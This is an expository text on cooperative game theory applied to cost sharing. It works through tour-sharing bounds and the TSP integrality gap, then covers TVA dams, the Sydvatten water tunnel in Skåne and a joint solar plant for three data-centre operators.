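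A spanning tree provides such a game when distances are the same in both directions. Removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that connects every farm to the client, so a coalition's shortest tree is never longer than its shortest tour. Bird's shares for the tree are therefore stable for the tour as well. A vehicle could drive along every link of the tree once in each direction, skipping places it has already visited, so the shortest tour is at most twice as long as the tree. Bird's shares therefore recover at least half the tour's cost. For the six farms, the tree is 30 km long, so the shares recover 53%.

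A better bound comes from what Faigle and colleagues call moats. A moat is a strip of constant width that separates some farms from the client. Any vehicle that serves a farm beyond the moat must cross it twice, so we charge the farms beyond it for twice its width and divide the charge among them in any way. A coalition's own tour must cross every moat its members pay for. If the moats do not overlap, the tour is at least as long as the total distance its members pay for, so the shares are stable.

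For the six farms, the best moats are a disc of radius 7.46 km around each outer farm, a disc of radius 0.54 km around each inner farm, a strip 1.20 km wide around the two farms on each road, and a disc of radius 0.27 km around the client. Together, these moats recover about 55.7 km, close to the most that any stable shares can recover.

The best moats are an optimal solution to the dual of a linear program called the subtour relaxation, which allows the vehicle to use fractions of a road link. If distances are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, the shortest tour is at most 3/2 times the value of this program. The moats therefore recover at least two thirds of the cost, leaving a subsidy of at most one third. They are also much easier to calculate than the shortest tour.

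### The 4/3 conjecture

Mathematicians have long conjectured that the true limit is 4/3. If so, the subsidy would never exceed a quarter of the cost, and no rule could guarantee a smaller one. Suppose that houses stand every 10 metres along three parallel streets, each 10 km long and 100 metres apart. The vehicle has to travel the length of the streets four times, about 40 km, because it must return to its starting point after serving the third. Any two streets can be served in at most 20.4 km, so stable shares cover no more than 30.6 km. As the gaps between streets and between houses shrink, the most that stable shares can cover approaches three quarters of the cost.

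The conjecture was still open in August 2026, when *An Asymptotic Framework for the Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Barta, Mastrolilli and colleagues, 2026) described the gap as a longstanding open problem. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) reports that the limit of 3/2 stood for 40 years before other researchers lowered it by 10⁻³⁶. The table of results in *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant* lists a later reduction of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Both reductions are too small to matter for the subsidy.

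*Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP* (Cook, Hougardy and Petrich, 2026) extends the exact computer calculations for tours with few stops. *The Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem is 4/3* proves the conjecture for tours of n stops when the relaxation's best solution uses at most n + 8 links.

The worst cases are also unusual. Faigle and colleagues report numerical experiments with many stops placed at random in a square, in which the shortest tour was only about 1.3% longer than the relaxation's value. They still conjecture that the core is almost always empty when there are many such stops.

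### What the farmers cared about

A logistics expert from the farmers' association told Besson Niebles and colleagues that some members believed they would pay less if they delivered their own produce, while others thought certain farms were too expensive for the association to serve. The study therefore protected only single farmers and groups of all but one farmer. This means that no farmer should pay more than the cost of going alone, and every farmer should pay at least what it adds to the joint cost.

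In a subadditive game, such a division fails to exist exactly when c(N) is greater than the total cost of the n groups missing one member, divided by n − 1. The difference is the subsidy:

c(N) − [the sum of c(N without i) over all players i]/(n − 1).

Each player belongs to n − 1 of the groups missing one member, so if none of these groups overpays, the total payment T is at most the groups' combined stand-alone cost divided by n − 1. The total reaches this maximum when each player i pays T − c(N without i). Each of these groups then pays exactly its stand-alone cost. No single player overpays either, because T is less than c(N), and c(N) − c(N without i) is at most c({i}) by subadditivity.

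For the hospitals, the formula gives a subsidy of 9 − 15/2 = 1.5 million. This equals the full cost of stability because each pair contains all but one of the three hospitals. The smallest tolerated overpayment per coalition is (n − 1)/n times the subsidy, or 1 million.

The six farms need no subsidy under this weaker standard. A tour that leaves out an outer farm is 40.8 km long, and one that leaves out an inner farm is 54.6 km. The six tours total about 286 km, and a fifth of that is 57.3 km, more than the full tour of 56.5 km. Charging each outer farm 16.5 km and each inner farm 2.3 km satisfies every group that this standard covers. The four farms on any two roads still pay about 0.3 km more than their own tour would cost, which is probably too little for them to organise their own delivery.

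The formula is also much easier to use than the full core. With 20 farms it requires 21 tours, while the core involves more than a million. For a local government budgeting for support, the study gives an even simpler limit. The subsidy is at most the average of the n − 1 shortest round trips between a farm and the client.

The association and the local government used the results in their discussions, but the real deliveries are more complicated than the model. There are several clients, the vehicle has limited room, and deliveries must arrive within set times. All orders also pass through a depot for packing, and some farmers might not use one if they left. Their stand-alone cost depends on whether they would, so the association must settle that before it can calculate what any group would save by leaving.

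## What shared projects have saved and whether they held together

Like the farmers' association, the partners in a large public project can only estimate their stand-alone costs, because nobody builds the separate systems that the joint one replaces. Any reported saving therefore compares an actual cost with an estimate.

### Three purposes for sixteen dams

By 30 June 1945 the Tennessee Valley Authority had invested 562.8 million dollars in 16 dams that served navigation, flood control and power generation together. Engineers estimated that separate systems for the three purposes would have cost 828.2 million. By that estimate the joint system saved 265.4 million, or 32%.

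The actual investment included $217.1 million in direct costs, which each serve a single purpose, such as a lock for navigation. The other $345.6 million was joint cost. One way to divide the joint cost is to subtract each purpose's direct cost from the cost of a separate system for that purpose, then split the joint cost in proportion to what remains. The table applies this method, with amounts in millions of dollars.

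| Purpose | Separate system | Direct cost | Share of joint cost | Total charge | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 104.2 | 145.5 | 80.0 |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 102.1 | 149.3 | 78.4 |
| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 139.3 | 267.9 | 107.0 |
| All three | 828.2 | 217.1 | 345.6 | 562.8 | 265.4 |

To test this game for subadditivity, we also need the cost of serving each pair of purposes. We can put limits on these costs without estimating them. A system for two purposes need not cost more than the whole system minus the third purpose's direct cost. It costs at least as much as a system for the more expensive of the two, because it could serve that purpose alone.

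| Pair | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost | Two separate systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation and flood control | 227.7 | 434.2 | 453.2 |
| Navigation and power | 374.9 | 515.5 | 600.5 |
| Flood control and power | 374.9 | 521.5 | 602.6 |

A system shared by any two purposes is cheaper than two separate systems, even at its highest possible cost. Adding a separate system for the third purpose brings the total to at least 600 million, even if the shared system's cost is the lowest possible, compared with 562.8 million for all three purposes together. All six mergers therefore lower the total cost, and the game is subadditive.

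The figures that settle subadditivity don't show whether the game has a core. With three players, a core requires the pairs' costs to add up to at least twice the joint cost. Here that minimum is 1,125.5 million, and the pairs' total could be anywhere from 977.6 to 1,471.2 million.

Navigation, flood control and power all belonged to the TVA and could not leave the project, so the dispute was over how to divide the costs. The TVA's electricity prices were meant to be a yardstick for those of private companies, and critics accused it of making its power look cheap by charging most of its expenses to navigation and flood control. In 1938, when a joint committee of Congress was about to investigate the question, the TVA's own financial committee published its division of the cost of the first three dams. According to Time, it assigned 49.4 of the 94.1 million dollars, or 52%, to power.

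The complaint depends on a number missing from the 1945 figures, the cost of a system for navigation and flood control alone. If that system would have cost less than the 294.8 million those two purposes pay in the first table, they are subsidising power; otherwise, power pays at least what it adds to the total. The missing cost could be anywhere from 227.7 to 434.2 million, so a critic and a defender of the TVA could both accept every figure in the table.

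The TVA still operates. Unlike its purposes, its customers may be able to leave, and a report by the State of Tennessee (2026) considers possible changes in its customer base.

### Six groups of Swedish municipalities

Young and colleagues worked out a much fuller cost table for 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden. They estimated the cost of meeting the growth in water demand that planners forecast in 1970 for the following decade. Since 18 players form 262,143 coalitions, they combined the municipalities into six groups by location, existing pipes and past cooperation, and treated each as one player. The table names each group after one of its members and gives stand-alone costs and three ways of dividing the joint cost, in millions of kronor.

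| Group | Municipalities | Stand-alone cost | By population | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ängelholm | 5 | 21.95 | 10.13 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| Helsingborg | 4 | 17.08 | 21.00 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| Kävlinge | 2 | 10.91 | 3.19 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| Lund | 1 | 15.88 | 8.22 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| Malmö | 3 | 20.81 | 34.22 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| Trelleborg | 3 | 21.98 | 7.07 | 19.18 | 19.49 |
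| All six | 18 | 108.61 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 |

A joint system would save 24.79 million, or 23%. The saving comes from a few neighbours. Only six of the 15 pairs can save anything by joining, and building separately is cheapest for the other nine.

| Merger | Apart | Together | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsingborg with Lund | 32.96 | 25.00 | 7.96 |
| Lund with Malmö | 36.69 | 31.10 | 5.59 |
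| Helsingborg with Kävlinge | 27.99 | 22.96 | 5.03 |
| Ängelholm with Helsingborg | 39.03 | 34.69 | 4.34 |
| Malmö with Trelleborg | 42.79 | 39.41 | 3.38 |
| Kävlinge with Malmö | 31.72 | 31.45 | 0.27 |

The Helsingborg and Malmö groups each control one of the region's two main lakes, and Helsingborg's had more spare capacity. Lund is close to both lakes but owns neither. Helsingborg, Lund and Kävlinge together can save 16.61 million, two thirds of what all six groups could save together.

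Six players have 301 possible mergers, and 300 of them do not raise total cost. The exception is merging the Ängelholm, Helsingborg and Lund groups, which cost 43.22 together, with the Malmö and Trelleborg groups, which cost 39.41 together. These costs add up to 82.63, but the published cost for all five groups is 83.00. The five could carry out both plans, so the published figure must be a misprint or an oversight by the planners. Correcting it to 82.63 gives the table's subadditive cover, which has the same core.

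The game isn't concave, because Malmö and Helsingborg are rival partners for Lund. Malmö adds 15.22 to the total cost if it joins Lund by itself, but 20.81, its full stand-alone cost, if Lund has already joined Helsingborg.

The core contains the nucleolus shares, so it is not empty. Under those shares, every coalition pays at least 1.6 million less than it would on its own. The Shapley value falls just outside the core because it charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 27.69 million for what they could build themselves for 27.26 million.

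The separable-cost method that water engineers commonly use does worse, charging the same three groups 29.80. It uses only what each group costs alone and what it adds to the cost of the other five. Tijs and Driessen point out that such methods ignore coalitions of intermediate size, and here a coalition of three has the best reason to leave.

Charging by population is simpler still, and the municipalities' own company divided its project costs this way. In this table the rule, which takes no account of the lake Malmö already had, would cost the Malmö group 13.4 million more than going alone.

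The joint plan also had little room for an overrun. The next cheapest arrangement, one system for Malmö and Trelleborg and another for everyone else, would have cost 88.36 million. If the joint system had cost 4.54 million (about 5%) more than planned and the alternatives had not changed, no division of the cost could have kept all six groups together.

Young and colleagues also examined who would pay for a 4 million overrun. Under the nucleolus and the separable-cost method, the Kävlinge group would pay less than it would without the overrun. The Shapley value would split the extra cost equally among the six groups, however small their stake. Young and colleagues preferred a variant of the nucleolus that divides an overrun in proportion to what each group saves by taking part.

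### What the municipalities did

The real project was larger than the system in the cost table. According to Persson and Johansson's *Driving forces behind organisational changes in water supply in south Sweden 1950–2010* (2010), Malmö, Lund, Helsingborg, Landskrona and Eslöv founded the company Sydvatten in 1966 to bring water from Lake Bolmen through an 80-kilometre tunnel. They divided the shares by population, which gave Malmö 60%. Kenneth Persson works for Sydvatten, so this is the company's side, though it includes some unflattering figures.

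The case for the tunnel weakened before digging began. In *Bolmentunnelbygget*, Persson (2025) reports that the estimated cost rose from 300 million to over 500 million kronor because of inflation and more detailed design. Meanwhile, water use per person began to fall. Planners had expected Malmö to use 380 litres per person a day, but in 1974 it used 338. A sugar factory that had needed more than 4 million cubic metres a season in the 1960s needed about 0.2 million in 1972, because it had begun recycling its water.

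In January 1975 the municipal boards of Malmö and Lund postponed their decisions. That winter Ingrid Sundberg, an opponent of the tunnel, told parliament that Klippan, Åstorp and Bjuv had declined to join because the connection would raise their water prices by 70% to 100%. The five founders nevertheless agreed that spring to guarantee the loans, and work began in May.

Seven more municipalities joined in 1976, which reduced Malmö's share to 39%. The owners then included every municipality in the four central groups of the cost table, but only Höganäs from the five in the Ängelholm group and only Bara, now part of Svedala, from the Trelleborg group.

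No one would have expected this from the cost table alone. Charging by population favours the Ängelholm and Trelleborg groups, which would pay less than half their stand-alone costs, and penalises Malmö. Yet those groups mostly stayed out, and Malmö stayed in. One reason is that the table covers ordinary waterworks and pipes for a single decade, whereas the municipalities were deciding whether to pay for a tunnel. Young and colleagues list three changes since the project began: it had become much more expensive, local sources looked more plentiful, and demand was growing more slowly. The first raised the cost of joining, and the other two lowered the cost of staying out.

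Malmö had the opposite problem. Persson and Johansson report that its own lake would meet its needs only until about 1980, so going alone was cheap in the decade that the table covers but not in the long run. Treating several municipalities as one player is also risky. Höganäs and Bara made different choices from their neighbours, so neither outer group acted as a unit.

### The price of joining late

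The twelve owners signed a new agreement in 1978. It let new members join only if they paid their full share of past investments with interest, so the price of joining rose every year. By the time Vellinge, a municipality south of Malmö, wanted to join, it would have had to pay more than 200 million kronor. Persson and Johansson conclude that the rule in effect shut out new owners.

Meanwhile, Sydvatten's large waterworks typically ran at less than 60% of capacity. When a plant has spare capacity, serving another town adds little to the total cost, so a merger can save a lot. Suppose serving a town would add 50 million to the company's costs, while renewing its own waterworks would cost the town 120 million. The merger would save 70 million, and any price between 50 and 120 million would benefit both sides. If the rule sets the price at 200 million, the town stays out and the saving is lost.

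The founders had taken the risk of building the tunnel, so they wanted municipalities that joined later to help pay for past investments. Otherwise, a municipality could have waited, joined cheaply, and shared the benefits without sharing the risk. But the rule doesn't recover any money from a municipality that refuses to join.

In 2003 the board dropped the old terms and began looking for new members. A municipality could now buy shares at the book value of the company's net assets, in proportion to its population, and had to make an interest-free loan on the same basis. Vellinge became the thirteenth owner in 2004, and Skurup, Svedala and Bjuv followed.

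The newcomers' stand-alone costs had also risen. Vellinge's new softening plant still did not work properly after major repairs. Other small municipalities needed to renew old waterworks and had trouble replacing engineers who retired. Ängelholm and Båstad expected demand to outgrow their own sources, according to the Nordic Investment Bank's *Sydvatten AB* (2013). The bank lent Sydvatten 67 million kronor for a programme that included a 20-kilometre pipe to connect them.

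Sydvatten has 17 owners and serves a million people, according to its *Strategisk plan 2026* (2025). All the 1976 owners remain, counting Svedala in place of Bara. Of the 18 municipalities in the cost table, 15 are now owners. The exceptions are Klippan, Åstorp and Trelleborg, all from the two outer groups.

The group held together and grew, but that is weaker evidence of a saving than it seems. In 2023 the company delivered about 46 million cubic metres of Bolmen water, an average of roughly 1,460 litres a second, or about a quarter of the 6,000 its permit allows. The owners paid for a tunnel four times as large as they have needed so far. They also share its risks, such as a 2008 collapse that led to two years of repairs costing 220 million kronor (Sydvatten, 2024).

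Once a tunnel is built, however, its construction cost no longer matters to a member thinking of leaving. The member compares its yearly payments with the cost of a new source of its own, since it may have closed its old source or stopped protecting it long ago. Persson gives the example of the regional supply from the Rappbode dam in Germany's Harz mountains. As more municipalities joined, the region abolished some of the zones that protected local groundwater. German researchers call the result a lock-in, because the municipalities want to use what they have already paid for. A shared project can therefore be stable once built even if some members would have been better off never joining.

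### Three data-centre operators and one solar plant

In contrast, the joint solar plant that Yu and colleagues modelled would save its three owners almost nothing. If each operator builds its own solar panels, the three gain a total of $22.348 million over 20 years compared with buying all their electricity from the grid, with future money discounted at 7% a year. If they build one plant together, they gain $22.367 million. The difference is about $19,000, or less than 0.1%. Spread over the 20 years at the same discount rate, that is about $1,800 a year, or $600 for each operator.

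In the model, the gain is small partly because panels cost 1,400 dollars per kilowatt whether an operator buys a few or many, so there is no fixed cost to share, unlike with the dams and the waterworks. The operators gain from pooling only when one has more solar power than it needs while another has too little. Alone, the first would sell its surplus to the grid for 4 cents a kilowatt-hour and the second would buy at 15 cents for most of the day. By pooling, they save the 11-cent difference. But the three centres use power at similar times, so one seldom has a surplus while another is short.

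With a subsidy of 4 cents for every kilowatt-hour of solar power that the operators use themselves, cooperation saves even less, about 11,000 dollars on a total of 30.1 million. The joint plant would also be 836 kilowatts larger than the separate plants combined and cost 1.17 million dollars more upfront. If panels cost 1% more, that difference would grow by about 11,700 dollars, about as much as cooperation saves.

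The game is superadditive, and Owen's dual prices give stable shares. In the subsidised case the three operators receive 10.954, 10.698 and 8.461 million dollars. Cooperation adds only 11,000 dollars in total and no operator can receive less than it would earn alone, so each share is within 11,000 dollars of what that operator could earn by itself. A small error in the forecasts could therefore make leaving more profitable for any of them.

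The model also leaves out the cost of reaching an agreement. Suppose that drafting and administering the contract costs 30,000 dollars over the 20 years. The unsubsidised joint gain falls to 22.337 million dollars, which is 11,000 dollars less than the operators would earn separately. The game is then no longer superadditive, for the same reason as when towns pay for every pair that has to coordinate. A contract among three companies for a plant worth 20 million dollars could easily cost more than 30,000 dollars.

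Data centres could still gain from sharing solar plants, because the model measures only the small saving from combining their demand and leaves out any saving from buying on a larger scale. One motive Yu and colleagues give for sharing is that individual centres are usually too small to justify a utility-scale plant, but their model charges a single operator the same price per kilowatt as all three together. If operators who built alone paid 2% more per kilowatt, their separate panels would cost about 400,000 dollars more, some 20 times the gain in the model.

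### Investing before the facts are known

The solar model also assumes that the operators know prices and demand for the next 20 years. Yu and colleagues point to other research that drops this kind of assumption. In *Dynamic Stability of Cooperative Investment Under Uncertainty*, Ketelaars, Borm and Kort (2025) combine cooperative games with real options, the theory of when to invest if waiting would bring better information. Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) study companies that invest together in edge computing (servers close to their users) without knowing how much revenue they will earn.

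A division of the expected saving that everyone in such a group accepts today may not hold once the outcome is known. The Swedish municipalities faced this problem with their tunnel. A 1972 forecast put the need for Bolmen water in 1980, but each later demand figure made the tunnel less urgent. Their company's permit gave it until the end of 1987 to finish, and it had drawn up a flexible timetable. The tunnel came into regular use in July 1987. By spreading the work over twelve years, the owners delayed part of the cost of capacity they did not yet need, without having to renegotiate who should pay for it.
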